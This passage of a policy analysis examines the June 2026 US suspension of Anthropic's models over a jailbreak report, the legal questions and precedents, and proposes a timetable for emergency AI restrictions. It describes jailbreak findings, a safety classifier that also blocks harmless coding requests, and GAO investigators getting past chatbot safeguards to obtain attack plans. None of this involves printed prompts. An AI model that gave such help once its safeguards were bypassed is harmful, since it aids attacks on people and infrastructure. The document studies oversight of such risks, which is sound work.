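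The possibility of a wider bypass could justify a short pause while testers looked for one. That reason is harder to reconcile with the government's other decisions, because the same risk existed on 9 June, when officials let the release go ahead, and on 30 June, when they allowed the model to return. Testers had also spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. Officials were apparently judging what the underlying model could do, while Anthropic was judging what the bypass let people do with it. This explains how the two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same report.

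The case for suspending Mythos 5 was weaker still. Its users, whom Anthropic had chosen individually, already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was of little use to them. Officials would have needed a different reason to suspend it, such as concern that a partner would pass on access.

The order's wording also did not match the threat. According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking access by foreign adversaries, although some people may have evaded the block. The order mostly extended the block to allies and foreigners living in the United States, and it did not bar American criminals from using the models.

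### Partial clearance and the end of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei took a smaller part in the talks, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

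On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

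The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*:

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

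In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing for joint research. Some of these commitments continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier, and the announcement includes no dates or amounts for the new resources.

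The company also trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong that the method could not be blocked, but apparently right that blocking it would make the model worse for defenders, because Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

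To avoid another argument of this kind, Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

1. how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
4. how easily others can find or obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, which matters most for deciding whether a suspension could help. With a shared scale, officials and the company would at least have been answering the same question on 12 June. But developers drafted the scale, and a government might reasonably set a lower threshold for action than the companies that lose money from a suspension.

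### Is using a model an export?

The order depends on treating access to a model as an export. US rules cover sending controlled items abroad and also "deemed exports", which means releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters or source code.

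BIS had long treated this kind of remote use as outside its rules. It said so in three advisory opinions about cloud software, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to a technology is not necessarily a release, because it may not reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

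In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the missing power to control foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited is a poor fit for a different reason. It covers only certain countries, but he applied it to people from every country, including allied ones. He also did not identify the military uses he had in mind. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using the rule to impose a worldwide requirement. Commerce had regularly used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to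 the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Lutnick's other legal basis, the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, is not limited to certain countries in the same way. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public comment process that this power requires. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the department's letters imposing export controls did not require one. That may be true of letters under the military-intelligence rule, but it does not explain how Commerce met the separate conditions for interim controls.

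Rozenshtein makes the best case for the government by asking what it was controlling. The model's parameters are the clearest example of controlled technology, but customers never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The model's answers are a stronger basis for the government's case because they do reach customers. Under the export rules, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so if Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might itself be an export.

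To ban all foreign access on this basis, the government would still have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers. The legal argument therefore depends on the same disputed facts as the security argument. The legal argument also doesn't match the letter's wording well. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with the letter available, points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help to build.

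The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this, so access to a model can transfer some of its ability. The essay replies that object code did not count as a controlled release just because someone could laboriously extract information from it. Even if a court rejected that comparison, distillation requires an enormous number of questions, which makes it a good reason to limit heavy users but a poor reason to bar every foreigner.

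Anthropic also had weak arguments available. The essay suggests that the company could have claimed the exemption for widely distributed software, but Anthropic had distributed only the model's answers. It kept the software on its servers, where users could not copy it.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the export control statute allows, and that the model and its answers were protected "informational materials".

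The controls ended a week later and Legion dropped the case, so the suit did not settle whether remote use of a model counts as an export. The government can make that claim again in another letter, and an emergency measure that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a court rules on it. Legion's lawyers discussed the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026).

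### What the 18 days gained and cost

The best-documented gain is the new classifier. Government pressure probably sped it up, since Sacks said that before the order, Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw. But the company did not need to take the model offline to train a classifier. Officials might have achieved the same result by threatening an order if Anthropic missed a deadline. They may have doubted a threat would work after the company refused their first request.

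The government also gained commitments from Anthropic and time for testing. There is no public evidence that the suspension prevented an attack, but it may have prevented some, because a criminal who gives up or chooses another model leaves no trace. In a July post for Luta Security, Moussouris argued that attackers had simply kept working with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. Her claim is plausible given Anthropic's tests, but it is also an inference.

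The most certain harm from the suspension is the loss of access. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the model had been available for only three days, so the figure presumably counts everyone who could have used it. Approved users of Mythos 5 lost access for at least two weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

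Nobody has published a figure for the flaws that defenders missed or left unrepaired because of the suspension. For open-source software, the loss was probably small. Maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so a short break in new ones did not delay their repairs. Companies with enough staff to repair their own code probably lost more. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and partners who still had Mythos Preview could have gone back to it.

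The stricter classifier may hinder defenders more than the suspension did, because it stayed in place afterwards. Stamos, quoted in *Fable 6*, expected US models to become much less useful for defensive work outside the trusted group. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms but did not say in its announcement how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement was worthwhile.

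Foreign governments learned that the United States could cut off their access to an AI model overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week before the order, the Trump administration had issued a memorandum meant to stop any vendor from disabling AI systems that the US military depends on. The order then made Anthropic cut off allies that were using the company's models to protect critical systems. Allies may now spend more on alternatives, but no measured shift toward them has yet been tied to the suspension.

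American developers also changed their behaviour. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, a decision Wingrove and Metz linked to pressure from the administration. One person told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", although Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed compulsory licensing ten days before the letter. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

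The case may also affect how jailbreaks are reported in future. Companies now know that reporting a jailbreak in another developer's model to officials could get the model taken off the market within a day. Competitors may be quicker to report weak findings, and researchers who depend on the model for their work may not report serious ones.

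## Ending an emergency measure or replacing it with a lasting rule

Officials can end an emergency measure in three ways. They can lift it, as the Commerce Department did with the June controls on Anthropic's models. They can let it expire on a date they set when they imposed it. Or they can replace it with a lasting rule.

If an emergency order has an end date, officials have to make a fresh case for keeping it. Without one, the company has to persuade officials to remove the order, and an official who fears blame for a later attack has good reason to leave it in place. The drawback of an end date is that the order can lapse while people still need it.

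"Is informed" letters are often precursors to broader public restrictions, according to Just Security, so the Commerce Department has experience turning emergency measures into lasting rules. For AI models, however, it would have to write most of the lasting rule from scratch. Permanent export controls depend on a list of categories. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that a Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

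### What to settle on the first day

Officials should state in the order when it ends, what finding would justify lifting it sooner, who decides, and what evidence agencies will collect in the meantime. These terms are harder to settle later because by then each side knows which answers suit it.

The end date should fall before the measure is likely to stop working. If an open-weight model catches up after four months, the last eight months of a one-year restriction on a closed model keep defenders from using a capability attackers already have.

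The condition for lifting an emergency order should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has met it. In June, David Sacks set the condition that Anthropic fix the flaw, but he did not say how well the fix had to work. A better condition would state the test, the number of attempts and the success rate that officials would accept. The order should also end if an open-weight model turns out to have the same ability, or if the owners of the affected systems finish their repairs early.

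The official who imposed a restriction is a poor choice to review it alone. If an attack happens after the official lifts it, people will know who made that decision, but few will notice the work that defenders could not do while the restriction lasted. A second official could decide whether to lift it, or the first could be required to publish reasons for going against the testers' advice.

Some of the evidence exists only while the measure is in force. Agencies can ask security firms whether attackers are switching to other models, and ask defenders what work they have had to stop. Nobody did this publicly during the June suspension, which is one reason its costs are hard to estimate.

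### Four systems that join a fast rule to a slow one

US agencies have faced the same problem with drugs, workplaces, exports and virus research.

| System | Trigger | Time limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary scheduling of drugs | An imminent hazard to public safety | Two years, plus up to one more | Permanent control or expiry |
| Emergency workplace standards | A grave danger to employees | Permanent standard due within six months | Five permanent standards from 11 attempts |
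| Export category 0Y521, as used for satellite-image software | A possible military or intelligence advantage | One year, normally renewable twice | Apparent expiry after three years |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Safety breaches at federal laboratories | None | A review framework after 38 months |

### New drugs

A chemist can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result legally until the government bans that too. Congress therefore allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to place a substance in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, before finishing the usual procedure. The DEA must consider the substance's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health, according to a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts.

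Under the *Temporary scheduling* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a temporary scheduling order cannot take effect until 30 days after the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) publishes its intention to issue the order and notifies the health secretary. The order then lasts for up to two years. It can be extended by up to one year, but only while proceedings for permanent control are pending. This condition is the system's best feature, because officials get more time only if they have started work on the lasting decision. In January 2017, for example, the DEA (2017) extended the temporary status of three substances.

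In 2012, Congress doubled both limits, from one year to two years and from six months to one year, according to a note in the U.S. Code. This allowed the emergency rule to last longer instead of speeding up the process for making a lasting one.

Even three years can be too short to replace an emergency measure with a lasting rule. In 2018, the DEA temporarily controlled a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Congress then extended the control through temporary legislation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* describes, and made the control permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the DEA first acted.

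Controlling a class of drugs is like writing a rule for every model with a certain ability, since both stop people from evading a narrow definition by making a new version. The comparison fails on timing, because a month's notice before restricting a model would give attackers a month to use it. It also fails on evidence, because the DEA can usually study abuse that is already happening, whereas a capability report may arrive before anyone has misused the model. Developers can also change what a model will do by updating it, while a drug's chemistry stays the same.

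### Workplace dangers

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard without consulting anyone if employees face a grave danger and the standard is necessary to protect them. The emergency text also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which is due within six months. OSHA acknowledges in the Code of Federal Regulations that this period is short and directs officials to work quickly.

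Szymendera (2022), in *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*, counted 11 emergency standards in the agency's history. Courts blocked four completely and one in part. Five led to permanent standards within a year, but all five date from before 1980. New laws and court decisions then added steps to the rulemaking process, and the average time to issue a major standard rose to nearly eight years. As a result, the six-month deadline for replacing an emergency standard with a permanent one has become almost impossible to meet.

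The asbestos standard of 1983 is the most useful case for AI. OSHA claimed that, without the standard, workers' exposure during the six months it covered would eventually kill 80 of them. An appeals court found the evidence for this figure too weak and added that existing rules on respirators already provided some of the same protection. The court considered the harm that a six-month measure could prevent, not the total danger of asbestos. Officials who restrict a model for 90 days should expect to be asked how much harm those 90 days of restriction would prevent.

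A voluntary fix can also remove the legal basis for an emergency rule. In 2006, unions asked for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring linked to lung disease. OSHA later told government auditors that it might have been able to prove a grave danger, but that food companies were already removing the chemical, which made it harder to show that a standard was necessary. A developer that agrees to withhold its model could likewise argue that an emergency rule is unnecessary.

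OSHA issued two more emergency standards during the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2021, after six months without a permanent standard, it withdrew most of the emergency standard for health care workers, even though the Omicron wave was building. It kept the requirements to record and report cases because they rested on a different section of the law. Officials who end an AI restriction could similarly keep a requirement to report misuse if they have separate legal authority for it.

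The other COVID-19 standard required large employers to make staff get vaccinated or take weekly tests. An appeals court suspended it on 6 November 2021, the day after OSHA issued it. Another court lifted the suspension in December, but the Supreme Court suspended the standard again on 13 January 2022. The majority thought OSHA could probably regulate the dangers of work but not a risk that people face everywhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* treats the case as a limit on the agency's authority. Other governments that use an old law against a new danger could face similar limits.

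Courts may be a weaker check on AI measures than they were on the vaccine standard. That standard affected thousands of employers, and 27 states joined the challenges to it. When an order targets one developer, that company has to choose whether to sue or negotiate. In June, Anthropic negotiated while one of its customers sued. Export law also rules out the usual grounds for suing over most such orders.

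### Satellite-image software

The closest precedent in subject matter is the temporary export category 0Y521. In *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export AI software that finds objects such as vehicles and houses in satellite images. The requirement covered every country except Canada. BIS decided, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, that the software might provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justified control. It cited no incident or misuse.

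An item stays in the category for one year. BIS can renew the listing twice if the US government has proposed an international control, and the head of BIS must make a special finding to extend it beyond three years. If BIS doesn't renew the listing or move the software to a permanent category, the software remains subject to the regulations but comes off the list, so most exports no longer need a licence.

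The US government made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 it had too little time to discuss the proposal. BIS explained this in its second renewal notice, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control to 6 January 2023. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022) reported that BIS was preparing to make the control permanent.

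The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) apparently neither extended the control nor gave the item a permanent category, so the control very probably lapsed in January 2023. The bureau's table of temporary items, which covers only items without a permanent category, still gives that month as the end date. BIS must publish any extension, but in June 2026 *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* of the Code of Federal Regulations showed no amendment to the table since January 2022.

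BIS could define the specialised mapping software by four technical features, including a graphical interface for marking objects. A frontier model has thousands of uses and no comparable list of features, so a rule would have to depend on test results. Waiting a year for an international meeting may be reasonable for mapping software, but it is too long for AI, because open-weight models could catch up with a restricted model in four to six months.

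### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, often to learn how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Federal laboratories had earlier mishandled anthrax and avian flu, according to *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017). Agency heads could exempt projects from the pause if they were urgently necessary for public health or national security.

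The pause in funding for gain-of-function research had no fixed end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The U.S. Government (2014) expected this to take less than a year, with six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy. The advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished in June 2016, after 20 months, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Writing the policy took another 18 months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) resumed funding on 19 December 2017, as announced in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

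Under the new framework, a health department panel would review the riskiest projects before they received money. One of the panel's eight criteria was that no safer method could answer the question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told CIDRAP that researchers could always meet this condition by asking a narrow enough question, such as whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended. Officials replacing an AI restriction could similarly try the new rule on one or two models before lifting the restriction.

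A policy to succeed the framework was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. By mid-September, the deadline had passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported. The new policy came more than ten months late. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 28 July as the release date.

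The government could enforce the 2014 pause by withholding funding, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to join. Most frontier AI developers do not depend on federal grants, so a funding pause would barely affect them. The government also had more time in 2014 because few laboratories could do the research, whereas several companies may reach the same AI capability within months.

### Acting first and consulting afterwards

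A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act makes an exception for "good cause", when consultation would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". An agency that uses the exception must explain its reasons in the rule. It can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invite comments, in response to which it may later change the rule.

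The exception would best fit an AI rule if proposing the rule publicly would cause harm, for example by prompting attackers to use a model heavily before access ended. It would fit badly if officials had known about the ability for months, because courts read the exception narrowly and are reluctant to accept an emergency that an agency created by its own delay.

BIS does not need good cause to skip public consultation on most export controls, because Congress has exempted them from that requirement. It still issued its 2020 satellite-image rule as an interim final rule with 60 days for comments, explaining that it wanted the control in force immediately but also wanted to hear from the public. Export Compliance Daily reported that companies were confused by the rule and worried that it would affect other AI products.

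The word "interim" does not limit how long a rule lasts. BIS still called the satellite-image control an interim final rule when the agency renewed it two years later. The control had a time limit only because the 0Y521 category had one, so an agency that uses an interim rule for AI should put an end date in the rule's text.

### Do temporary measures become permanent?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that emergency powers tend to outlive emergencies. He wrote that the US government grew during the world wars and the Depression and shrank only partway afterwards, because each crisis left behind new agencies, legal precedents and a public more used to intervention. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the opposing case in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that legislators who know little about a new danger can act for a limited time, see what happens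 and decide again with better information. A mistaken law then ends unless they vote to keep it.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, supports Higgs's argument. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were set to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. The temporary control of fentanyl-related drugs also became permanent.

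Emergency rules issued by agencies have been less durable. OSHA did not try to extend any of the early emergency standards that led to permanent ones, and it withdrew both COVID-19 standards within about six months. BIS renewed the satellite-image control twice and apparently let it lapse the third time. In these examples, the measures that Congress could renew as often as it liked survived, while those ended where the law limited what an agency could do alone. That is a reason to cap the number of extensions, though these cases are too few to show how often expiry clauses are renewed in general.

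A measure can last a long time without being a mistake. Congress may have been right to keep the fentanyl controls, since fentanyl was still killing people in 2025. The better test of Gersen's argument is whether officials learned anything before they renewed a measure. BIS's 2022 renewal notice fails this test because it explained the delays at Wassenaar but gave no evidence that the control had kept the software from anyone. An expiry clause gives officials an occasion to learn, but it does not ensure that anyone collects the evidence.

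Higgs's argument also applies to changes that an expiry date does not end. The June controls lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's stricter classifier and its commitments to the government remained. When officials review an emergency order, they should also review any promises a company made to be released from it, and set end dates for them.

### A timetable for a 90-day restriction

The following timetable is a proposal for restricting a closed model. The restriction would first last 90 days, which leaves time for one 30-day extension before an open-weight equivalent might appear, at four months.

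| Day | What officials do | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Issue the order with its end date, lifting condition and deciding official. Exempt defenders and start collecting evidence | The developer agrees to an equivalent restriction voluntarily |
| 7 | Receive the government testers' report on the original finding | If the testers cannot reproduce it, lift the order |
| 14 | Receive test results for rival models | If an open-weight model has the ability, lift the order. If a closed rival has it, cover both or lift |
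| 30 | Publish a summary of the evidence and costs, and decide whether a lasting rule is needed | If the costs now exceed the likely benefits, lift the order |
| 45 | Have outside testers attack the developer's fix, and publish any draft rule for comment | If the fix meets the lifting condition, lift the order |
| 75 | Close comments and announce whether the order will lapse or a new rule will replace it | If new evidence justifies more time, publish it and extend once |
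| 90 | Let the order lapse, or bring in the new rule | An extension lasts until day 120 at the latest |

Most of the possible savings come from the early checks. At the hypothetical $8 million a day used earlier, the order would cost $720 million over the full 90 days. If a failed test led officials to lift it on day 7, it would cost $56 million.

As with temporary drug scheduling, officials could use the extension only if they had already published a draft of the lasting rule, so they could not use it to put off deciding whether they wanted one. They would also need new evidence, which BIS did not offer when it renewed its software control.

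Ninety days is far too short to make an ordinary rule, so the new rule on day 90 would usually be an interim one. It should apply to every developer whose model has the capability and expire after perhaps a year. Officials might instead keep only a reporting duty. Either choice requires legal authority, which officials should start looking for in the first week.

Both sides could abuse the timetable. A developer might deny testers access and wait for the order to expire, so days without access should not count towards the 90 days. Officials might let the order lapse and issue an identical one the next morning. Commerce could promise not to do this without new evidence, but only Congress could make the limit binding, since the current law on interim export controls sets no end date.

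The timetable needs one change for a developer that plans to publish its model's weights, because officials cannot reverse publication. The delay should extend automatically to day 120 if the testers have not finished by day 90. If the testers are late because the government gave them too few staff or too little computing power, the developer should still be free to publish after day 120.

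## Turning capability reports into lasting policy

One capability report can justify restricting a model for 90 days, but it is rarely enough for a law that will bind every developer for years. Officials who want a lasting rule have to:

1. gather reports from developers, outside evaluators and government testers;
2. make the results comparable;
3. work out whether they show a trend or one unusual model;
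4. choose an instrument, such as a technical standard, an agency rule or a statute;
5. consult the people and companies it would affect;
6. adopt it;
7. review it once it is in force.

Legislators often start drafting before the first three steps are finished, so they may write a rule around whichever finding reached them first.

### Comparing reports and finding a trend

Officials could ask every tester to include the same older model, which would add little to the cost and make results from different tests easier to compare. Suppose one developer reports that its model completes 70% of a set of hacking tasks, and a rival reports 45% on a different set. If the older model scores 60% on the first set and 20% on the second, the first set is easier, and the rival has probably made the bigger advance despite its lower score.

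Legislators need the scores of several successive models on the same test, because the latest score alone doesn't show how fast a capability is improving. Suppose the latest model scored 60%. If the previous two, released at four-month intervals, scored 20% and 40%, then models will probably be able to do almost everything in the test by the time a law takes effect a year later. If they scored 56% and 58%, legislators have more time.

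Such a report also leaves out rival models. A rule based on Mythos Preview alone would have become too narrow within three weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

Secrecy can keep a report from influencing policy at all. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST declined to comment, so the motive is unconfirmed.

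Some participants in the earlier tests had found categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use. In July 2025, the administration called for more tests of this kind and ordered changes to the framework. But outsiders who wanted to comment on those changes could not read the earlier testers' findings.

Secret evidence also causes legal problems. US courts generally expect an agency to reveal the technical data behind a proposed rule so that people can challenge the data. An agency that withheld only the prompts might still meet this requirement, but it would struggle to defend a rule based on a fully classified test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that too much secrecy causes mistrust abroad and prevents people outside government from responding.

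Voluntary reports have a different bias. Officials regulate what they happen to see and miss what developers conceal, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) call "governance by streetlight" in *The Next Mythos Moments*. They think that after the treatment of Anthropic in June, executives who found a dangerous biological ability in a model might hesitate to tell the administration.

### Choosing an instrument

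The evidence should narrow the choice of policy. If one company has weak safeguards, an agreement with that company may be enough. If several closed models have the same dangerous ability, officials need a general rule. If an open-weight model has that ability, funding defenders would do more good.

For biological threats, Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures take so long to put in place that governments have to start before any model poses such a threat. Officials therefore have to act on forecasts instead of waiting for a capability report, and forecasts are easier to dispute than test results.

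CSET suggests an easier first step, in which CAISI develops best practices with companies and outside experts. This can show whether a later rule would be workable. For example, companies may find that they can apply an agreed risk threshold, but that nobody can yet meet a required level of resistance to jailbreaks. Legislators would want to know this before making either one compulsory. However, best practices are voluntary, so the companies most in need of a rule can ignore them.

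### The GAO's tests of four chatbots

A 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, shows how evidence enters the slow process of making lasting policy. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers.

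The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) chose four chatbots using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving mass casualties and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid, and tested each chatbot once.

The tests triggered safeguards on all four chatbots, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them each time and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, they judged the resulting plans "largely viable", although some answers contained errors such as inaccurate maps. The GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which result, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

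One success shows that a determined person could get past the safeguards of the version tested, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen. Even if we treat the four chatbots as interchangeable, four successes in four tests are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the chatbots.

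The more serious gap is that the GAO did not compare its results with those of people who had no AI. It acknowledged that many of the details were already on the internet, but wrote that AI had completed in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months", according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic raised the missing comparison, the GAO replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The claim about weeks or months is therefore an estimate that the GAO did not test.

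The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, which makes the chatbots' contribution harder to isolate. A better test would give the same scenario to two groups, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine. Experts could then score the results without knowing which group produced them.

The GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. By then, the companies had newer models. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of ChatGPT's responses and said that it generally refused more often or gave safer answers, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Anthropic said it could not verify the GAO's findings.

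The GAO made no recommendations. Hassan, who is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, told reporters she would look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. She plans to hold a hearing on AI risks in January 2027, at least seven months after the tests.

The GAO's evidence supports requiring regular independent tests, because they would supply the missing comparisons. The evidence is too weak to justify a numerical threshold or a penalty for one company. Senators could use the hearing to ask the GAO to repeat both scenarios on all four companies' current models. The results would begin to show a trend and would check OpenAI's claim of improvement.

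### How long lasting rules take

In a 2009 report, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average to develop, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Most of the work happens before the public sees a draft.

The EU has two main routes to lasting policy. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can pass legislation, or the Commission can adopt a delegated act, a rule made under a power an earlier law gave it. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this to six.

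The table measures AI progress by the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases in early 2026, which was 49 days. The last column shows how many new models that developer would release during each procedure at that pace.

| Procedure | Example and period counted | Length | Releases at the 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency rule with public comment | Average of the 16 rules in the GAO's 2009 report | About 4 years | 30 |
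| EU legislation | AI Act, from the proposal in April 2021 to the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 | 4 years and 3 months | 32 |
| EU amendment | Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, from the Council's position to application | 264 days | 5 |
| EU delegated act | Objection period under the AI Act, without drafting | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 4 |
| California law | SB 53, from introduction in January 2025 to effect in January 2026 | Just under a year | 7 |
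| New York law | RAISE Act, from introduction in March 2025 to effect in January 2027 | 22 months | 14 |

The last column overstates how much AI changed while the older laws were in progress, because companies released models less often then. Some releases also bring only small gains. Even so, a federal agency that proposes a rule about a specific model can expect that model to be obsolete long before the rule is final.

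State legislatures look fast partly because of the starting date used. California took almost two years to legislate, counting from February 2024, when a stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, was introduced. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024, after months of argument over many of the same questions. An emergency can shorten the last stages of lawmaking, but legislators still need a text that people have already debated.

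Congress has made less progress. In July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins considered a major AI law unlikely in 2026 and warned officials not to wait for one. Standards and test methods also take time to develop, so an agency that already has them can put a new statute into effect sooner.

### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

The quickest complete example in the table began with a scandal around the start of 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok helped create millions of these images, including some of children. EU legislators responded by adding a ban to the Digital Omnibus, a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act.

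Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems* (2026) lists the main steps:

- **13 March 2026:** the Council agrees its position on the bill.
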